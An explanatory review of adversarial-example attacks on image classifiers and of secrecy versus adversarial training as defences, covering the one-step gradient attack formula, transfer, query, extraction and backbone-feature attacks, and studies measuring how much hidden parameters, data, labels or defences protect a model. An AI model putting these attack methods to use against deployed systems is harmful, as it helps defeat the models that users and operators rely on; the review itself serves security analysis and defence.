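# Secrecy as a defence against adversarial attacks on AI models, and where it is not available

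## What can be hidden about a model, and how would an attacker use it?

In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input to try to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the model under attack is the target model. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. An attacker needs information about the model to work out which alteration will succeed, so one practical defence is to keep that information secret. A developer can withhold the model's design, the numbers it learned in training, its training data and some of its outputs. How much each secret protects the model depends on what an attacker would do with the information.

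In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) altered a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University, to fool a common image classifier. The classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence. After a series of small changes to the pixels, it labelled the picture a triceratops with 99.9% confidence, though the two versions look identical to the human eye. The attack needed no more than 20 lines of code and about a second of computing, but it also needed an exact copy of the model, which Lohn had.

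Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace adversarial attacks to work from 2004 on spam filters, when a few well-chosen words in an email could fool a filter. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, then found that deep neural networks had the same weakness, and that an input altered to fool one network could also fool a second network trained on different data.

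A change to an input counts as "slight" if it stays within a numerical limit. In the usual definition, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an altered version x' of a natural input x is an adversarial example if D(x, x') ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x', where D is some measure of distance. The limit ε (epsilon) is called the perturbation budget. For images, the most common measure is the largest change to any single number in the image, so ε limits the change to each one. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 16/255 in its attacks on commercial models that handle images and text.

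Researchers use the budget for convenience, and real attackers don't have to keep to it. A malware writer can change any amount of the code as long as the program still does its harm. But Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose, such as "triceratops". Targeted attacks generally require more information about the model.

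### The one-step attack

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer from the numbers that make up an input, and outputs the answer with the highest score. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it computes the scores. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and rises as the correct answer's score falls relative to the others.

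The gradient is a list with one entry for each input number. Each entry gives the direction and rate at which the score (or the loss) changes when that number increases slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls, while an attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input so that the loss rises. Computing the gradient exactly requires the parameters, because the computation runs backwards through the model layer by layer and uses them.

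Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one line:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, θ the parameters and J the loss; ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry in the gradient, so every input number moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Because the limit ε applies to each number separately, the attacker gains nothing by changing any of them by less. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

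A model with three inputs, a, b and c, is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it outputs "yes" when the score 2a − b + 3c − 0.9 is above zero and "no" when it is below. At a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 0.2, so the model outputs "yes". Assume that this output is correct and that the attacker can change each input by at most 0.05.

The gradient of the score is the list of weights: 2, −1, 3. To lower the score, the attacker moves each input against the sign of its weight, decreasing a and c and increasing b. These changes lower the score by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, a total of 0.3, and the output flips to "no".

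Now give the same budget to an attacker who has to guess the signs and gets one of them wrong.

| Directions | a | b | c | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Wrong on a | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.1 |
| Wrong on b | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Wrong on c | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.2 |

If the attacker moves b, the input with the smallest weight, in the wrong direction, the score ends up exactly on the boundary. Moving c in the wrong direction cancels the effect of the other two moves, so the score does not change. Only one of the eight possible combinations of up and down takes the score below zero.

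With three inputs, an attacker could try all eight combinations of signs, but an image has far too many inputs for that. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best attack on a linear model like this one shifts the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs (here 0.05 × 2 × 3 = 0.3). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Even if every weight had a size of only 0.001, a budget of 8/255 would move the score by about 4.7. Random signs with the same budget would typically move it by only about 0.012, because nearly all the small changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the parameters can therefore move the score almost four hundred times as far as one who doesn't, while altering the image by the same amount.

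The one-step attack works on many real networks even though they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues first tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. On GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, they changed the label of a picture with a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

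They took this as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave so much like linear models. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. For the attacker, this mostly means that a gradient becomes less accurate as the input moves away from where it was computed. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one and pull the input back whenever it leaves the budget. This method is called projected gradient descent, and Lohn used it on the image of Healy Hall.

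### What a developer can withhold

The parameters are the secret that matters most directly, because an attacker can compute the gradient from them. The US non-profit MITRE describes a second advantage in *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks on AI. An attacker with a copy of the model can build and test adversarial examples offline, where the owner is unlikely to notice.

A model's architecture is the kinds of layers it has, how many there are, and how they connect. In the three-input example, the architecture is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the parameters are the four numbers. Knowing the architecture alone doesn't give an attacker any signs to follow, but it does let them choose a good surrogate model, a stand-in that they own and can inspect freely. Architecture is also hard to keep secret. Many production systems use well-known designs, and *AESOP* (2026)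 lists response times and deployment documents among the sources that reveal which design a system uses.

An attacker can also use the training data, or similar data they collect, to train a surrogate whose boundaries between answers fall in roughly the same places as the target's. Similar data is easier to get than the original. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* and found none that assumed the attacker had plenty of data that only partly matched the target's, although they think this is probably the most realistic case.

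The set of labels is the list of answers the model can give. To plan a targeted attack that makes the model answer "triceratops", an attacker has to know that "triceratops" is on the list. According to MITRE's *Discover AI Model Ontology*, attackers find the list in configuration files and documentation, or query the model until it has produced most of its answers.

A usable model has to return some output, but its developer can hide part of what it computes. Confidence scores give a number for each possible answer, while label-only output gives just the chosen answer. In the worked example, an attacker who lowers c slightly and sees the score fall learns the sign of c's weight. With label-only output, the same change still returns "yes", so the attacker learns much less.

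The last thing a developer might hide is the defence itself, meaning anything added to resist adversarial examples. One type of defence cleans up the image with a filter before it reaches the model. The filter includes a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient, so an attack that follows gradients stalls. An attacker who knows about the filter can get round it by running the image through it as normal, but treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This gradient is only approximately right, but it is good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

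Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this trick and two related ones on nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on broken or missing gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one failed in part. For the six, taken on their own, accuracy under attack (the share of adversarial examples answered correctly) fell to between 0% and 9%. This shows how much a defence can depend on the attacker not adapting to it. It does not measure what hiding the defences would have achieved, because all nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge.

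Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to rely on keeping a defence secret. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Adversarial training does not depend on secrecy. The developer trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct answers, so that it learns to resist them.

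None of this secrecy removes the model's adversarial examples, the inputs that fool it, even if nobody can find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, normally have such inputs.

### From white-box to black-box

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target's internals, a black-box attacker knows nothing about them, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Definitions of white-box vary. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives its white-box attacker the architecture, parameters, defence, loss function and gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds the training data, and classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as grey-box. This difference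 doesn't matter for the one-step attack, because its formula uses only the parameters, one input and that input's correct answer.

Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing at all about the target. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals. Suya and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who can query the target and those who cannot, such as a malware author with no access to the victim's scanner. They then divide the first group by whether a query returns a label, the scores of the top few answers, or all the scores.

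An attacker without the parameters has four main ways forward.

- In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate and then uses it on the target. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in this way with images they had made on public models.
- In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many inputs and uses its answers to improve the next attempt. This takes far less access than a white-box attack, but MITRE's *Black-Box Optimization* warns that it is generally less effective and that the owner may be watching the queries.
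- In model extraction, the attacker collects the target's answers to many inputs and trains a copy on them, or uses the answers to recover part of the model.
- In theft, the attacker takes the parameters themselves, by breaking into the developer's systems or with the help of an insider: an employee, contractor, supplier or partner with authorised access.

Poisoning is a separate kind of attack, in which someone tampers with the training data before the model exists. An attacker who steals the parameters can run the one-step attack exactly as written. An extracted copy may be only approximate. The attacker then uses it as a surrogate, and some of the gradient signs will be wrong.

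## Why rely on secrecy instead of a model that resists attack?

The argument for secrecy rests on four claims. The strongest attacks need information about the model's internals. A model trained to resist attacks is less accurate on ordinary inputs and costs more to build. Keeping a model's details private requires little of its owner. And an attacker who lacks those details has to experiment, which gives the owner a chance to notice the attack.

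*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the claim about inside information bluntly: "releasing a model's architecture and parameters enables strictly stronger attacks in the ML world". The team had full access to machine-learning products with millions of users and had attacked them. They reasoned that an attacker without the parameters has to estimate the gradient from the answers to many queries. They also observed, without endorsing the practice, that designers of such systems prefer to hide the design. They asked for research into systems that stay secure after the details become public.

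In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues advise the US Department of Defense to protect "its AI implementation details or its training data" so that an enemy is less likely to develop an effective attack. They don't call secrecy the best defence, and in their small test, attackers without any of this information still did most of the damage.

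### What resistance costs

Papers on resistant models usually report clean accuracy (the share of ordinary inputs answered correctly) and accuracy under attack. They rarely report how an ordinary model does on the same task, so a reader can't tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% is two points below an ordinary model's or ten. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 resistant image classifiers. For 90 of them, it uses a published figure for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training.

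| Images and limit on the change | Models with an exact match | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack (all models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 41 | 7.9 points | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total distance | 9 | 4.0 points | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 10 | 14.0 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small pictures sorted into 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. "Total distance" is the straight-line distance between the two versions of an image. The ImageNet loss is probably an underestimate, because Bunzel took most of the ordinary models' scores from a training recipe that developers have since improved.

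The most resistant ImageNet model in the comparison gets 78.8% of ordinary images right and 62.1% of adversarial ones. The best ordinary model gets 91.0% of ordinary images right. This gap has narrowed, as the average accuracy of resistant ImageNet models on ordinary images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the newest that Bunzel could include.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, attribute the loss of accuracy to what the models learn. An ordinary model learns correlations that help it predict but that an attacker can easily break, and a resistant model does without them. The paper also says that training a resistant model takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation. That is high for the basic method, because each step of the attack used in training takes about as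 much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step attack requires roughly eleven times the usual amount. Bigger models and extra data can push the total much higher. Few firms have the staff for this work, either. In a survey the paper cites, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign people to it.

This money also buys only limited protection. The accuracies under attack in the table hold only for attacks within the stated limit, which real attackers can ignore. Lohn adds that a defence against changes with a small average size may fail against changes with a small maximum size.

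### What secrecy costs

AI companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and train their models, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Their reasons are often commercial. A firm that sells access to a model over the internet already keeps the parameters on its own servers, so it gets any protection this offers against adversarial attacks without extra work.

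Other kinds of secrecy do have a price. Biggio and Roli list four defences that work by hiding information:

- collecting training data at varied times and places, so that an attacker can't easily gather a matching set
- using classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, such as several models combined
- denying access to the classifier or its training data
- adding randomness to the output, so that an attacker who probes the model gets imperfect feedback

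Combining models means running all of them on every input, and random outputs are as imperfect for honest customers as for attackers. Lohn notes a similar problem with limiting queries, since a company that earns money from each use of its model doesn't want people to use it less. Secrecy therefore has few drawbacks when it protects parameters on a server, but more when it protects outputs. Biggio and Roli also warn that hiding information doesn't always help, since attackers have used surrogate models to get round defences that hide the gradient.

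The chance of noticing an attack is harder to estimate. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom broke a system on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the parameters. An attacker with a copy of the model can practise on it, but not on the rest of the system. The researchers therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Secrecy should make an attacker need more attempts, though someone who prepares the attack on a surrogate model may make very few on the target itself.

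Noticing an attack only helps if the owner can respond. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues consider it often trivial to update a model against a specific adversarial example once someone has spotted it, although they admit that spotting it depends partly on luck. But in the products Evtimov and colleagues examined, other software depended on the exact pattern of a model's outputs, so engineers could not quickly deploy a new version, and known weaknesses stayed open for long periods.

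### When does a resistant model pay for itself?

Raff and colleagues compare the two options by the expected cost of their mistakes. An ordinary model has accuracy A, and a resistant one has accuracy A − z, so z is the accuracy given up. A fraction p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ, and a mistake on an attacked input costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that every attack on the resistant model fails, which leaves the resistant model with its usual error rate. Leaving training costs aside, the two models are equally expensive when

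cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The left side is the ordinary model. Cancelling what the two sides share leaves cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z, and so

z = p·cₐ·A / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

A resistant model is worth having if it gives up less accuracy than this. (The simplified equation that Raff and colleagues print contains a slip: one term reads cₙ where it should read cₙz. Their result for equal costs, z = pA, is correct.)

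In one example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. If mistakes on attacks and on normal inputs are equally bad, the resistant model breaks even when it loses 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate. The average losses that Bunzel measured were all much larger, so the ordinary model is clearly the better choice in this example.

If a mistake on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the break-even loss becomes 0.95/1.99, or about 48 points. A resistant model that was wrong more than half the time would still do less harm overall. At a ratio of ten to one, the break-even loss is 8.7 points, close to the average loss on ImageNet.

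Raff and colleagues accept that the costs of attacks and other mistakes can differ by orders of magnitude. A lender that approves a bad loan by mistake may recover some of the money through the courts, while a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. The equation therefore supports their advice that most companies should not build resistant models only if attacks are rare or cost little more than other mistakes. They also say that a resistant model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but in the equation the acceptable loss rises with A.

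Both of their assumptions about success rates favour the resistant model. In Bunzel's comparison, the average resistant ImageNet model gets only 46.7% of adversarial examples right. At that rate, if the average loss of accuracy is 8.5 points and 1% of inputs are attacks, a mistake on an attacked input has to do about 18 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake before the resistant model is the better choice.

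Secrecy affects the other assumption, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If only a share s of attacks succeed, and the model handles the rest like ordinary inputs, the break-even loss shrinks to s times its former value. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for attackers who knew everything. At a 33% success rate, the break-even loss falls from 48 points to about 16, which is still more than the average loss on any of Bunzel's four tests. So when a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, this degree of secrecy doesn't remove the case for using a resistant model.

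The cost of training makes the resistant model even less attractive. If D is the extra training cost per prediction and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the extra training is justified only if each mistake costs more than D/(pA − z). If z is pA or more, it is not justified however much a mistake costs.

### How likely is an attack?

The value of p depends on what attackers want and what they know. Raff and colleagues estimate it for nine combinations. They use "evasion" for what this section calls an adversarial attack. Their estimates are judgements about an average company, and most are not based on measurements.

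| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Unrealistic (p ≈ 0) | Unrealistic (p ≈ 0) | Impractical (p ≈ 0) |
| Copying the model or recovering its training data | Solvable (p low) | Solvable (p low) | Impractical (p ≈ 0) |
| Evasion | Realistic (p low) | Realistic (p medium) | Impractical (p ≈ 0) |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the owner is negligent, and "impractical" ones need so much information that they aren't worth the attacker's effort. "Solvable" attacks have good remedies other than a resistant model. One remedy is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness so that outputs reveal little about any one person in the data. Only black-box and grey-box evasion count as realistic, and their damage ranges from low to high.

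Secrecy is the reason to expect few white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model. Raff and colleagues reason that an attacker who has learned that much about a system probably has easier ways to cause harm. For example, someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more simply alter the patient's record. This argument holds as long as learning about the model requires a break-in. If the owner publishes the parameters or sells a product that contains them, an attacker can get them without breaking in, and there is no longer any reason to treat the probability of a white-box attack as close to zero.

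Their review of eight case studies, most of them from MITRE's catalogue, supports the same conclusion. They found resistant models most useful in two situations, both of which leave the owner unable to rely on secrecy. In the first, an attacker has already stolen data, which makes a white-box attack more likely. A face-recognition company exposed itself to this risk when a badly configured web service let anyone obtain its training data and code. In the second, the model ships to users who can reverse-engineer it, as happened with an antivirus product.

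Raff and colleagues say that governments, banks, and suppliers whose models end up inside their customers' products should worry most about adversarial attacks. They expect the danger to grow because, as companies close the ordinary gaps in their security, these attacks will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore want every company to include resistance to them in its long-term plan.

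### Measures outside the model

In most other cases, Raff and colleagues would change the system around the model. To defend against adversarial attacks, they suggest restricting who can get a prediction by requiring a credit card or an access key. Hand-written rules can add a further check. Retraining the model regularly, such as every quarter, can make an attack stop working before it is of much use.

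They also recommend having people carefully label a random sample of inputs to audit the model's predictions, which gives a statistical upper bound on p. If 300 randomly chosen inputs contain no attacks, the owner can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of all inputs, provided the auditors would recognise an attack. Knowing the customers also helps. If a user of a translation service appears to live in France but queries many language pairs that don't include French, that is worth investigating.

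Other measures protect the data. A cryptographic signature on each training example and its label reveals any later tampering. The owner can also keep a clean archive offline and work from a watermarked copy. The watermark may help identify a thief who uses the data.

One of their cases shows why such measures can matter more than the model. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest also checking fingerprints, or having people register in person and collect a cryptographic key. Neither remedy requires the office to hide anything about its model or train a better one, so developers have options besides secrecy and resistance.

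### Kerckhoffs's objection

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military cryptography, one of which was that security should not depend on a secret design. Modern ciphers follow this principle. Everyone may know the method, and users protect only a key, which they can change if someone steals it. Carlini and colleagues say a machine-learning defence may keep a similar secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it. A model's parameters are hard to replace because the model has to be trained again.

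Hall and colleagues make two objections to "security by obscurity", the practice of relying on hidden designs. The first is that it creates false confidence, because an owner who has never faced an informed attacker doesn't know how weak the system is. For example, Athalye and colleagues broke published defences that the developers might still trust if they had kept them secret.

The second complaint is that secrecy shuts out people who could find faults. Software companies once threatened researchers who reported security flaws, and many now pay them. Hall and colleagues describe a similar change with anonymised data. Organisations released datasets believing that nobody could identify the people in them, until researchers identified people in data from AOL and Netflix. The published attacks changed how organisations handle such data. However, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools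 forbid or discourage this kind of testing.

The comparison with computer security depends on whether the owner can fix the weaknesses outsiders find. A software company can usually patch a bug soon after hearing of it, but Lohn likens machine-learning weaknesses to hardware flaws, which are hard to fix. Publishing a model's parameters immediately gives attackers an exact gradient, while the owner may receive reports of weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to remove. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing the measure an AI system optimises can also make the system easier to game, and they find no good parallel for this in computer security.

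An owner can still get outside scrutiny without publishing the parameters, by letting selected testers examine them in private. Hall and colleagues don't ask for every detail to be disclosed, and they favour telling the developer about a flaw before telling the public. A private audit addresses much of the complaint about false confidence, but it involves fewer people than publication would, and the owner chooses them.

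### Secrecy as one layer

Hall and colleagues criticise secrecy as the main protection, but they grant that the idea of protecting a system by hiding how it works is "in a technical sense correct". If a developer builds in the best available defences and then withholds the details, attackers must work out the design before they can look for its weaknesses.

Experiments on transfer attacks support this concession. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, some with a defence and some without. Attackers could do better when their surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Revealing that a model has a defence can therefore help an attacker, even if the developer doesn't reveal how it works. The study also modelled this as a game, and the defender did better when the attacker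 had to guess whether the target had a defence than when the attacker knew. The result covers only transfer attacks, and an attacker who can query the target may be able to find out whether it has a defence.

This kind of secrecy works alongside resistance, because the attacker has something to guess only if some developers defend their models. It also fits the advice of Evtimov and colleagues to plan for attackers who know the defences. A developer can test the system against people who have all its details, fix the weaknesses they find, and still keep the details private.

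## How much protection does each secret give?

Researchers can measure how much protection a secret gives by attacking the same model with and without knowledge of the secret and comparing how many answers the model still gets right. The protection depends on what else the attacker knows. Keeping the training data secret, for example, gives little protection against someone who already has the parameters. Most tests cover only attackers with full knowledge or none, but a few tests on image classifiers have measured the levels in between.

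### Five levels of knowledge

In their study for RAND, Zhang and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to fool a military defender's classifier. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10 until it labelled 73% of pictures correctly, then attacked it with the one-step method on 10,000 pictures not used in training. The attacker could change every pixel and had one of five levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left | Work needed before the attack |
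|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and architecture | 65 points | 8% | None |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% | Train a surrogate |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% | Guess the architecture, train a surrogate |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% | Collect data, train a surrogate |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% | Collect data, guess the architecture, train a surrogate |

With everything hidden, the model kept 18% accuracy instead of 8%. The team judged that either result would be bad enough to disrupt the defender's operations. The attacker with no inside information turned at least 55 of every 73 correct answers into wrong ones, a success rate of about 75%. That is more than twice the 33% in the experiments that Raff and colleagues cite. In the earlier example, where a successful attack did a hundred times the usual harm, a 75% success rate would raise the loss of accuracy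 worth accepting for a resistant model from 16 points to 36.

The table also shows how much protection each secret gives, but the amount depends on the order in which the secrets leak. If everything starts out hidden, the defender loses 2 points when the training data leaks, 3 when the architecture leaks, and 10 when the parameters and architecture are stolen together. But if the data and architecture are already public, the defender loses only 2 more points if the parameters leak too, because the attacker can already train a surrogate that works almost as well as the original.

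Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the parameters and the training data first. Their results support protecting the parameters, but don't show that the data matter more than the architecture. Knowing only the architecture helped the attacker one point more than knowing only the data, and the study has no error bars. With 10,000 pictures, the choice of pictures alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.4 points. Training the same network again from a different random start could also change the result.

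Not knowing the architecture was also a mild handicap in this test. The attacker guessed wrong, but the guessed network was of the same type and half the size. (The study says the target had 64 hidden layers and the attacker's network 32, but one of its notes calls the model a three-layer network, so the numbers may refer to filters within a layer.) The dataset probably helped the attacker too, because the team suggests CIFAR-10 is so uniform that a surrogate trained on the attacker's own data may end up very similar to the target. When the team heavily blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera or resolution, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

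The attack was also basic. It took one step, and the attacker without the parameters used a single surrogate and none of the methods that help an attack carry over to other models. Better attacks would lower both ends of the scale, by amounts that can't be estimated from this test.

In this study, secrecy is therefore justified more by the extra work it gives the attacker than by the accuracy it saves. An attacker with the parameters can start immediately, while one with nothing must first collect and label a dataset. According to a note to the study, revealing the details gave the attacker only "minor attack advantages", which the defender should weigh against the burden of keeping the secret.

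### Training data and the list of labels

Attackers who have to collect their own data will rarely have the target's pictures or its exact set of labels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) say in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that most tests of transfer attacks have nevertheless trained the surrogate and the target on overlapping data. To see how much this overlap helps the attacker, they downloaded about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on a small, hand-checked subset.

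Their targets were three standard networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained the surrogates on between two and about 25 classes, with roughly 1,000 pictures per class. Ten of the classes were not among the targets' 1,000. The team then trained another network to turn random noise into patterns that fool the surrogates when added to a picture. They compared the results with attacks built on surrogates that shared the targets' training data and all 1,000 labels.

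| Surrogates used together | Fall in accuracy, own pictures and 24 classes | Fall in accuracy, target's data and labels | Value of the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 points | 57.8 points | 3.9 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 points | 67.5 points | 10.4 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 points | 71.9 points | 13.8 points |

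Hiding both the data and the labels therefore reduced the fall in accuracy by between 4 and 14 points. This probably overstates the benefit of secrecy, because the attackers in the two columns also had different amounts of data. ImageNet has more than a million training pictures, while the 24-class surrogates were trained on about 24,000. An attacker who does more work can close some of the gap. With the three surrogates in the top row, accuracy fell by 33.6 points when they were trained on two classes, 40.3 with 14 and 53.9 with 24.

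More overlap doesn't always help the attacker. With the surrogates in the bottom row, going from 14 classes to 24 reduced the damage from 61.0 points to 58.1. The researchers also reversed the roles, using ImageNet models to attack the models they had trained on their own pictures. When the target had 24 classes instead of 14, attacks from one group of surrogates did 16.6 points less damage, while attacks from the other two did 16.5 and 26.2 points more.

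Jalwana and colleagues suggest that the labels matter because a classifier learns whatever separates its own classes from one another, so two models can recognise the same object from different parts of the picture. A model that only has to tell trucks from everything else can rely on a detail that would be useless to a model that also has to recognise tanks and police vans. An attack that disturbs the details the surrogate relies on works on the target only if the target relies on them too. Attackers can't tell whether it does by counting the classes the two models share. They could train two models of their own on different classes and test whether attacks made on one work on the other, but the result would be only a rough guide to the real target.

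*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* shows that a targeted attack can succeed even when the surrogate and the target have no labels in common. The attacker first works out which of the surrogate's classes correspond most closely to each of the target's, then pushes the picture towards the classes related to the desired answer. The attacker still needs the target's list of labels.

Secrecy also makes the result of each attempt less certain. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, and Katzir and Elovici found it almost impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model. This uncertainty matters little to a spammer who can send thousands of messages, but someone who has a single chance and would be caught after a failure has more reason to hesitate, even if the average success rate is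 75%.

### The public model underneath

Many companies start from a public model, called a backbone, that has already learned to turn a picture into a list of useful numbers, or features. They add a few layers and train the result for their own task, which is known as fine-tuning. They may keep the finished model's parameters secret, but anyone can download the backbone.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much protection the remaining secrets give in this situation. They built 352 models from 21 backbones, varying the fine-tuning dataset, the number of added layers (one or three), and whether fine-tuning changed all the parameters or only the added layers. They attacked each model using others built on the same backbone, in about 20,000 combinations, and compared the results with those of a white-box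 attack.

The attack weakened most when the surrogate and the target differed in which parameters had been fine-tuned. A different dataset mattered less, and a different number of added layers mattered least. But the developer's choice of which parameters to train had more effect than keeping that choice secret. Models with only their added layers trained were easy to fool using almost any surrogate, while models with all their parameters retrained were much harder to fool, and knowing more about them hardly helped the attacker.

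The team also tried an attack that uses nothing except the backbone. Write B(x) for the features that the backbone computes from the original picture x, and B(x') for those of the altered version. The attack uses projected gradient descent to increase

1 − cos(B(x), B(x'))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. The attack starts from a slightly randomised picture because the cosine is at its maximum at the original, where its gradient is zero. The attack doesn't use the target's labels or its added layers. The added layers then receive features that no longer describe the picture, so they often give a wrong answer.

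This attack did better than almost all of those made on fine-tuned surrogates and often came close to the white-box result. In a separate test on one backbone, Arakelyan and colleagues gave a second attacker the backbone and every detail of the fine-tuning except the final parameters. The attacker who had only the backbone did at least as well on average, so the other details added very little. They also report that the backbone attack beats a strong query attack, but that comparison is weak because the query attack could send only ten queries per picture, and they say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

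For a product built this way, the name of the public model may therefore be the detail most worth hiding. It can leak in the ways mentioned earlier, and *AESOP* notes that attackers can also identify a design by fingerprinting, which means recognising a model from its behaviour. A custom design may leave them without a close surrogate. The attack in that paper, which tries to overload systems made of several models, then has to rely on repeated queries and becomes slower and less precise.

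### Whether the model has a defence

A developer can also keep secret whether the model has any defence. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum measure the value of this secret. They tested nine transfer attacks using 181 public models, 92 undefended and 89 defended, with 18 serving as surrogates and the rest as targets.

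Matching the surrogate to the target helped the attacker most against undefended models. On CIFAR-10, undefended surrogates raised the error rate of undefended targets by an average of 71.4 points, while defended surrogates raised it by 19.3. For defended targets, undefended surrogates raised the error rate by 2.5 points and defended surrogates by 8.1. The attacker didn't need to know which defence the target used, because a surrogate with a different one still worked. How well the surrogate resisted attacks made no consistent difference.

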